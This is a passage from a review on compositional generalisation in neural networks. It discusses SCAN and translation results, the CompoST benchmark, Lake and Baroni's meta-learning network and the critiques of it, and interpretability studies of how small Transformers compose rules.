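Rankings of six models are coarse, since swapping two neighbours changes τ by 0.13. On several SCAN splits, most models also scored close to zero, so their order was partly due to chance. However, Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.026) between how difficult two splits were and how closely their rankings agreed, so low scores are unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

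Even a change of vocabulary can alter how models rank. Replacing words in SCAN's "turn left" split with nonsense strings produced a ranking whose agreement with the original was only 0.23 to 0.29, although the rules and the kind of combination being tested stayed the same.

### From SCAN to translation

In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni and colleagues asked whether changes that help a network on SCAN also help it translate. They made two changes to a Transformer. The first multiplies the output of each self-attention layer by a learned number between 0 and 1. The second lets the network learn how strongly to attend to words at each distance. Together, the changes raised accuracy on the jump split from 3.4% to 43.0%.

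On German-to-English translation with plenty of training data, the BLEU score barely changed, going from 34.64 to 34.66. A version that replaced self-attention with convolutions did better than the original on the jump split (25.7%) but worse on translation (33.44 BLEU).

The gains were larger where data were scarce. The first modified network raised BLEU for English-to-Nepali translation from 4.43 to 5.01, a relative gain of 13% but an absolute gain of about half a point. A system with that score still translates very poorly.

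Chaabouni and colleagues also built a translation test modelled on the jump split. French puts some adjectives before the noun, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response), and others after it, as in "réponse spécifique" (specific response). The researchers filtered a large English-French corpus so that each of eight nouns appeared with only one adjective, and so in only one order. The 659 test sentences combined these nouns with adjectives that take the opposite order. They counted a translation as correct if it contained both the expected noun and adjective, because the networks usually failed by dropping the adjective or replacing it with a synonym.

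By this measure, the modified Transformer did 14% better than the ordinary one in relative terms, although its BLEU score was only 0.57 points higher. SCAN thus seems useful for predicting how well a model handles rare combinations of words, but poor at predicting translation quality when data are plentiful.

### Tests built for large language models

Since researchers can rarely tell which combinations are new to a large language model, one response is to check whether it knows the parts and then see whether it can combine them. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, did this with questions that a model must turn into queries for DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Reworded slightly, three of their examples are:

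1. Who is both Michelle Obama's husband and Malia Obama's parent?
2. Who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child?
3. Who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is also Malia Obama's parent?

The first two questions contain everything a model needs to answer the third. Every long question in the dataset comes with all the shorter questions it contains, so Schmidt and colleagues can compare a model's answer to the long question with its answers to the shorter ones.

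They report two scores, both from 0 to 1. The first, F1, measures how closely the answers that a query returns match the correct ones. The second also uses F1 but measures whether the model behaves compositionally. A correct answer counts in the model's favour only if the model also correctly answered all the shorter questions contained in the full question. If it got any of those wrong, the correct answer counts against it, since it may have used a shortcut. A wrong answer also counts against the model if it had correctly answered enough shorter questions to cover the whole question.

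The three versions of the dataset limit training questions to different lengths, measured as a share of the number of facts in the longest question. The table shows the best results on the test questions.

| Condition | Up to 75% | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, answers | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuned, compositional behaviour | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Parts given in the prompt, answers | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
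| Parts given in the prompt, compositional behaviour | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The fine-tuned model, GPT-4o-mini, scored at least 0.92 on its training questions in all three versions, so it had learned the parts but often failed to combine them. When the prompt contained shorter questions and queries that together covered the whole question, scores depended much less on the length of the training questions. But the scores never rose above 0.57, although the model no longer had to remember any of DBpedia's vocabulary.

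Schmidt and colleagues tested models from 2024, including Llama 3.3, which are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They acknowledge that success on CompoST would not prove that a model composes meanings, because the test checks only necessary conditions.

*ClassicLogic* (2026) moves further from language by using classic puzzle games to test compositional generalisation. It argues that SCAN, COGS, gSCAN and CFQ, along with similar tests that use images, mainly measure an implicit understanding of composition.

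## Evidence beyond accuracy: errors, controlled tests and internal analysis

Tests meant to measure the same ability often rank models differently, so another accuracy score is unlikely to settle whether a network has learned rules. Some researchers have instead studied which commands a network gets wrong, or changed one feature of a task at a time. Others have examined the internal workings of trained networks.

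### Errors that rules would not produce

In one typical run of Lake and Baroni's "turn left" test, the network mistranslated 45 of 1,208 commands. All 45 joined two phrases, one of which was plain "turn left" (22 cases) or "turn left thrice" (23 cases). Yet the network had learned "turn left" in training, and it correctly translated "turn left thrice" as a standalone command, as well as "turn left thrice and turn left". It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not the simpler "jump right and turn left".

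A missing rule can't explain this pattern. The test set has 406 joined commands that contain plain "turn left", so the network got about 95% of them right. A learner with the wrong meaning for "turn left" would have failed on nearly all of them, while one that knew the phrase and the rules for "and" and "after" would have failed on none. Lake and Baroni concluded that even where the network seemed to have learned systematic composition almost perfectly, it had done so "in a very counter-intuitive way".

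Dessì and Baroni found a similar pattern in a network that did much better on the hard splits. They took an existing convolutional network designed for tasks such as translation and changed only settings such as its size and learning rate. It scored 100.0% on the random split, 69.2% on the jump split and 56.7% on "around right". It was nearly perfect on "turn left" but scored close to zero on the length split, because it had learned nothing about output positions beyond those in training.

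Dessì and Baroni counted the network's errors for each word in SCAN and found them spread fairly evenly over all the words. This suggests that a score such as 69.2% does not come from learning some rules but not others, for example the rule for "twice" but not the one for "thrice". Each rule in SCAN belongs to a particular word, so the errors would then have been concentrated on the words whose rules the network had not learned.

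The network also sometimes executed one command correctly but failed on another that differed only in a single verb. It executed "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". On the "around right" split, it executed "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right".

Such pairs are evidence against the network having learned the rule for "after", because that rule applies whatever verbs the two phrases contain. "Walk" and "run" appear in exactly the same kinds of command in SCAN, so a learner that applied the rule to one would apply it to the other. A trained network that always picks its most likely action gives the same answer every time, so its failure on "jump left after run" is a stable part of what it learned, unlike the occasional slip that a person who knows a rule might make.

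A list of known phrases would cover only 4.2% of the jump split, so the network had done more than store phrases. Dessì and Baroni concluded that it had generalised a great deal without anything like rule-based reasoning, and that the line between statistical pattern matching and symbolic composition may be less sharp than researchers had assumed. For example, a network might compute something close to the rule for "after", but neighbouring words could still change the result.

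The kind of error also depended on the architecture. Networks whose decoders used a narrow window of outputs tended to skip part of a sequence, such as one of the four turns in "jump around right". Those with wider windows more often produced the wrong action, such as a left turn instead of a right turn. Removing attention from some decoder layers had little effect on scores on the random split but usually lowered them greatly on the other two.

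### Training on many small grammars

In 2018, Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn to look for rules if it practised on many tasks governed by similar rules. They later developed this idea into a method called meta-learning for compositionality. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they used it to train an ordinary Transformer with about 1.4 million parameters.

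Each training task, or episode, has its own small language of invented words. In one such language, "dax" means RED, "wif" means GREEN and "lug" means BLUE. Other words are functions:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is RED RED RED.
- "Blicket" places one colour between two copies of another, so "wif blicket dax" is GREEN RED GREEN.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is BLUE RED.

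A learner who has worked out these meanings can combine them. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, because "kiki" puts the result of "lug" (BLUE) before the result of "wif blicket dax" (GREEN RED GREEN).

In each training episode, the network receives up to 14 study examples and a new instruction, and training adjusts its weights according to how well it answers. The next episode uses a different randomly generated grammar, in which "dax" may be another colour or a function, so memorising its meaning is useless. Only a way of using the study examples carries over between episodes. After 50 passes through 100,000 such episodes, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and tested the network on new grammars.

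Twenty-five people took the same test, seeing 14 study examples and then answering ten new instructions. The table compares their results, in per cent, with those of the most systematic of ten trained networks.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Correct answers longer than any study example | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| Errors that turn each word into one colour | 24.4 | 56.3 |
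| Errors on "kiki" that keep the original order | 23.3 | 13.8 |

The network's figures come from answers sampled from the probabilities it assigned. When it always gave its most likely answer, it got everything right. Lake and Baroni presented these results as a successful response to Fodor and Pylyshyn because the network had no built-in symbolic machinery.

The similarity in errors is partly a product of the training, in which Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers with typical human mistakes, at roughly the rates they had observed in people. A symbolic model with the grammar built in, which made the same kinds of mistake, predicted people's answers about as well as the network did. The comparison therefore shows that a standard network can be as systematic as people on this task, but not that people solve it in the same way.

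Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN, reassigning meanings among the existing words from one episode to the next. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five runs.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random split | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| SCAN, jump split | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
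| COGS, familiar structures | 93.92 | 99.13 |

Changing the meanings of words is much like adding artificial verbs, because both train a network on the same rules with many different words. It also has the same limit, as it failed completely on SCAN's length split and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

Lake and Baroni said they expected the network to succeed only if the test episode as a whole resembled the episodes it trained on, although the test instructions could differ from the study examples within that episode. They wrote that their method does not automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised.

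### What the 95.2% measures

Critics asked how much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge this answered. Woydt and Wüst (2025) argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such networks could do these tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) followed up with a much larger set of tests in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*.

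Willkomm and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence that a network applies rules systematically. The weakest is accuracy on a benchmark. Behavioural evidence is stronger, and comes from testing whether the network still applies a rule after a controlled change to the task's structure. The strongest would be to recover an explicit grammar from the network's internal computations and show that it predicts the network's answers. They collected evidence only at the first two levels. Failure at these levels can show that a network does not apply rules systematically, but success can't prove that it does.

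A separately trained copy of the Transformer got 95.2% of the new instructions right in the 200 validation episodes that Lake and Baroni had released. Replacing the words in each grammar's rules with placeholders shows what was new in these episodes, because it leaves only the form of each rule, such as "a function that repeats whatever precedes it". In 178 of the 200 grammars, the three functions had a combination of forms that also occurred in training. Another 21 grammars combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form.

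For most of these grammars, then, only the pairing of words with meanings is new. This resembles SCAN's random split, where the commands are new but the phrases in them are familiar. Working out the meanings from 14 examples is still an achievement, but the score is little evidence of whether the network could learn a new kind of rule.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average. The Transformer scored over 99% on instructions without a function, but 74.0% when the outermost function joined two arguments that could each be several words long. In one episode, its accuracy under repeated sampling was only about 40%, and it often treated the word for "twice" as "thrice". Lake and Baroni's released models also did badly on this episode.

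Accuracy fell with instruction length even within the range used in training, from 98.4% at two words to 64.5% at eight. At nine words, one more than the training maximum, it was 16.3%. The network almost never produced more than eight colours, because it had learned to stop there. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) also reported failures on longer outputs.

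### Rules in unfamiliar forms

Willkomm and colleagues tested rule learning more directly by inserting chosen functions into new episodes. The study examples demonstrated each function, and the network had to apply it to other words. The table gives the Transformer's percentage accuracy at repeating study examples and at following new instructions. F is the function word, and *a*, *b* and *c* are colour words.

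| Function | Study examples | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| *a* F, familiar form | 100 | 94 |
| *a* F *b*, familiar form | 100 | 95 |
| *a* F *b*, new pairing with a familiar seven-colour pattern | 100 | 95 |
| F *a*, function word first | 91 | 45 |
| *a* F *b* *c*, three arguments | 100 | 34 |
| *a* F *b* gives *a* *a*, so *b* has no effect | 100 | 31 |
| *a* F gives *a* | 38 | 6 |

The third row is a control. Its functions take two single words and produce a seven-colour pattern that the training grammars had used only with functions of another form. The network did as well on these functions as on familiar ones, so a complicated or unfamiliar pairing did not by itself lower accuracy. Accuracy fell when the function broke a convention that all the training grammars shared, even though the study examples demonstrated that function just as often.

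The last function is the simplest because it leaves its argument unchanged. But every one-argument function in training had produced at least two colours. When Willkomm and colleagues gave the network this function with a single colour word, it repeated the colour in at least 95% of cases. The network had evidently learned that functions lengthen their input, and it applied this pattern despite being given evidence to the contrary.

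A second regularity in training was that each colour word stood for exactly one colour. In another test, the study examples implied that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW, but the word never appeared alone. Given "dax" by itself, the network always answered with a single colour, even in episodes where it reproduced all 14 study examples.

These regularities are shortcuts that work in validation only because the validation grammars share them. But Lake and Baroni had already said they did not expect the network to succeed on forms it had not practised, so failures on functions with three arguments limit the scope of their claim without contradicting it.

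### The parts right and the whole wrong

One test by Willkomm and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it used only familiar kinds of rule and instructions of familiar length. In the same episode, they demonstrated a function *f*, which puts its second argument before its first, and a function *g*, which keeps its arguments in order. They then asked the network to combine the two.

In the instruction "*a f b g c f d*", the study examples imply that *g* applies first, to *b* and *c*. If capital letters stand for the colours, the first *f* then moves A behind B and C, which gives B C A. The last *f* moves D to the front, so the answer is D B C A.

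Willkomm and colleagues also posed the two stages as separate questions. For the second stage, they replaced the first part of the instruction with words for its correct result. The table shows the percentage accuracy on 5,000 sets of questions.

| Question | Instruction | Answer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | *a f b g c* | B C A | 100 |
| Second stage | *b c a f d* | D B C A | 98.8 |
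| Whole | *a f b g c f d* | D B C A | 0 |

When the roles of *f* and *g* were exchanged, the network answered both stages correctly in 100% of cases but the whole problem in only 2.6%. A computer check showed that the study examples left only one possible answer under the kinds of grammar used in training. Networks that Lake and Baroni had trained themselves showed the same pattern, including one whose training data contained no human-like mistakes.

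About 80% of the wrong answers to the first version reversed all four colours to D C B A, which would be correct if all three functions were *f*. The network answered instructions of that kind perfectly, so length alone can't explain its failure. But an instruction that contains only *f* is easier, because reversing the whole list gives the right answer however one groups the words. The network may have learned to reverse the whole list and applied this where it no longer worked.

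Lake and Baroni could reply that an episode within the range of the training data can still be unusual. Only about 8% of training instructions had six or more words, and about three quarters applied at most one function. They claimed success only for episodes like those in training, and a mixed chain of three functions is arguably too rare in training to count as one.

A drawback of this reply is that a network lacks the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn considered essential if it needs practice with each way of combining two rules it already knows. More practice might fix this chain, but Willkomm and colleagues argue that it would only make one more structure familiar, with no guarantee that the network could handle the next. They cite a similar result from visual puzzles, where leaving two-step combinations out of training lowered accuracy on three-step ones from 87% to 21%.

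A second reply is that nobody knows how well people would do on these instructions. Lake and Baroni claimed that their network was as systematic as people, who got about a fifth of the original test wrong. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people, so their results don't refute that comparison. People might also do badly on a chain of three invented functions, at least without pen and paper.

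The network failed only when it had to carry out both stages in one go. It succeeded when the experimenters gave it the first stage's result, much as least-to-most prompting helped a language model on SCAN's length split. Letting the network use its own intermediate answers might therefore solve the problem. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that much larger models have similar weaknesses, but they tested only small networks trained on this task.

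### Looking inside a network

Behavioural tests can rule out explanations, but they cannot distinguish between two strategies that always give the same answers. Only examining how a network reaches its answers can do that, and the 2018 experiment with severed decoders did not examine this.

In their original SCAN study, Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final hidden states for different commands by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. After training on the jump split, the state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), and "run twice" was close to "look twice" (0.72). The nearest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, and the nearest to "jump twice" was "walk and walk", at 0.19. The network did not represent "jump" as another verb, which fits its almost total failure on that split.

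An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, tried to turn this kind of analysis into a general measure. If a network composes meanings, it should be possible to compute its internal state for "jump twice" from its states for the parts. They measure how far a network departs from this by

error = average distance between Φ(*e*₁ ∘ *e*₂) and Φ(*e*₁) ⋆ Φ(*e*₂)

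Here Φ(*e*) is the network's state for an expression *e*, *e*₁ ∘ *e*₂ is the combined expression, and ⋆ is an operation that a separate small model learns. An error of zero would mean that the states combine in a perfectly regular way.

An and Du trained small Transformers on commands similar to SCAN's and added meaningless words to the training data. As they increased the number of these words from 0 to 15, accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to about 42%, and the error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to the results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Training networks to keep the error low significantly improved accuracy (*p* = 0.023).

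A low error on this measure, however, is poor evidence that the network composes, because An and Du define the state for the combined expression as the average of the states for its parts. If the learned operation receives both parts, it can reach zero error just by averaging them, even for an untrained network. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the added words could have affected both quantities independently. It would be better to take the combined state from the network itself, as Lake and Baroni did with the encoder's final state.

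The most detailed internal evidence comes from a small Transformer trained on a task much like Lake and Baroni's. In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) traced its computation through individual attention heads, the units that move information between positions in a sequence. The network had two encoder and two decoder layers with eight heads per layer, and answered 98% of 2,000 new episodes correctly.

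Suppose the study examples say that A is red, B is blue and D is pink, and that "A S D" gives pink red. S therefore swaps its arguments. The question is "B S A", and the answer is red blue. The network finds it in five steps:

1. Each symbol in the study examples picks up its position in the question. B is marked as first and A as third.
2. The colours take over these marks from their symbols, so blue is marked as first and red as third.
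3. In the example for S, each colour in the answer picks up the position of its symbol on the left. Pink comes from the third position and red from the first.
4. The decoder reads the answer in this example from left to right. It starts with pink, and so looks for the third position.
5. An output head finds the colour marked as third in the question, which is red, and produces it. The decoder then moves to the next colour in the example, which sends it to the first position, and produces blue.

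Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the signal from chosen heads with its average over many inputs and measured how much this disturbed the next step. They also predicted that if the output head relies on position marks, exchanging the marks of A and B would make it attend to blue instead of red. It did, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation between internal states and answers.

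This mechanism is general in one respect, because it works with positions regardless of which symbols fill them. It also resembles the pointer that Bastings and colleagues described for SCAN, except that a study example determines where the pointer goes next. Tang and colleagues provide direct evidence that a trained network can solve a compositional task by pointing, which the SCAN experiments had only suggested.

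The circuit may also explain the failures that Willkomm and colleagues observed. It fills a demonstrated pattern with new symbols, which is enough to apply one function. To apply a second, a network would have to use the first function's output as the second's input, and none of the five steps does that. But Tang and colleagues studied a smaller network and did not examine chains of functions, so this explanation is a conjecture.

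They showed that exchanging the marks changed where the output head attended, but not that it completely changed the network's answers, since several heads do similar work. Finding the circuit also took a lot of manual effort, and they leave open whether larger models contain similar circuits. Willkomm and colleagues add that an intervention can have the predicted effect without revealing the mechanism a network normally uses. In their view, circuits for single tasks do not meet their third level of evidence, which requires a whole grammar.

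A designer can also make the grammar open to inspection by storing it outside the network. MIRAGE, the system described in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, extracts explicit rules from examples and keeps them in a library. Its Transformer reads these rules and resolves one level of nesting at a time, and the system feeds each result back for the next pass. But its designers built in this feedback loop, so its near-perfect scores on SCAN don't show that an ordinary network would learn such a loop from data.
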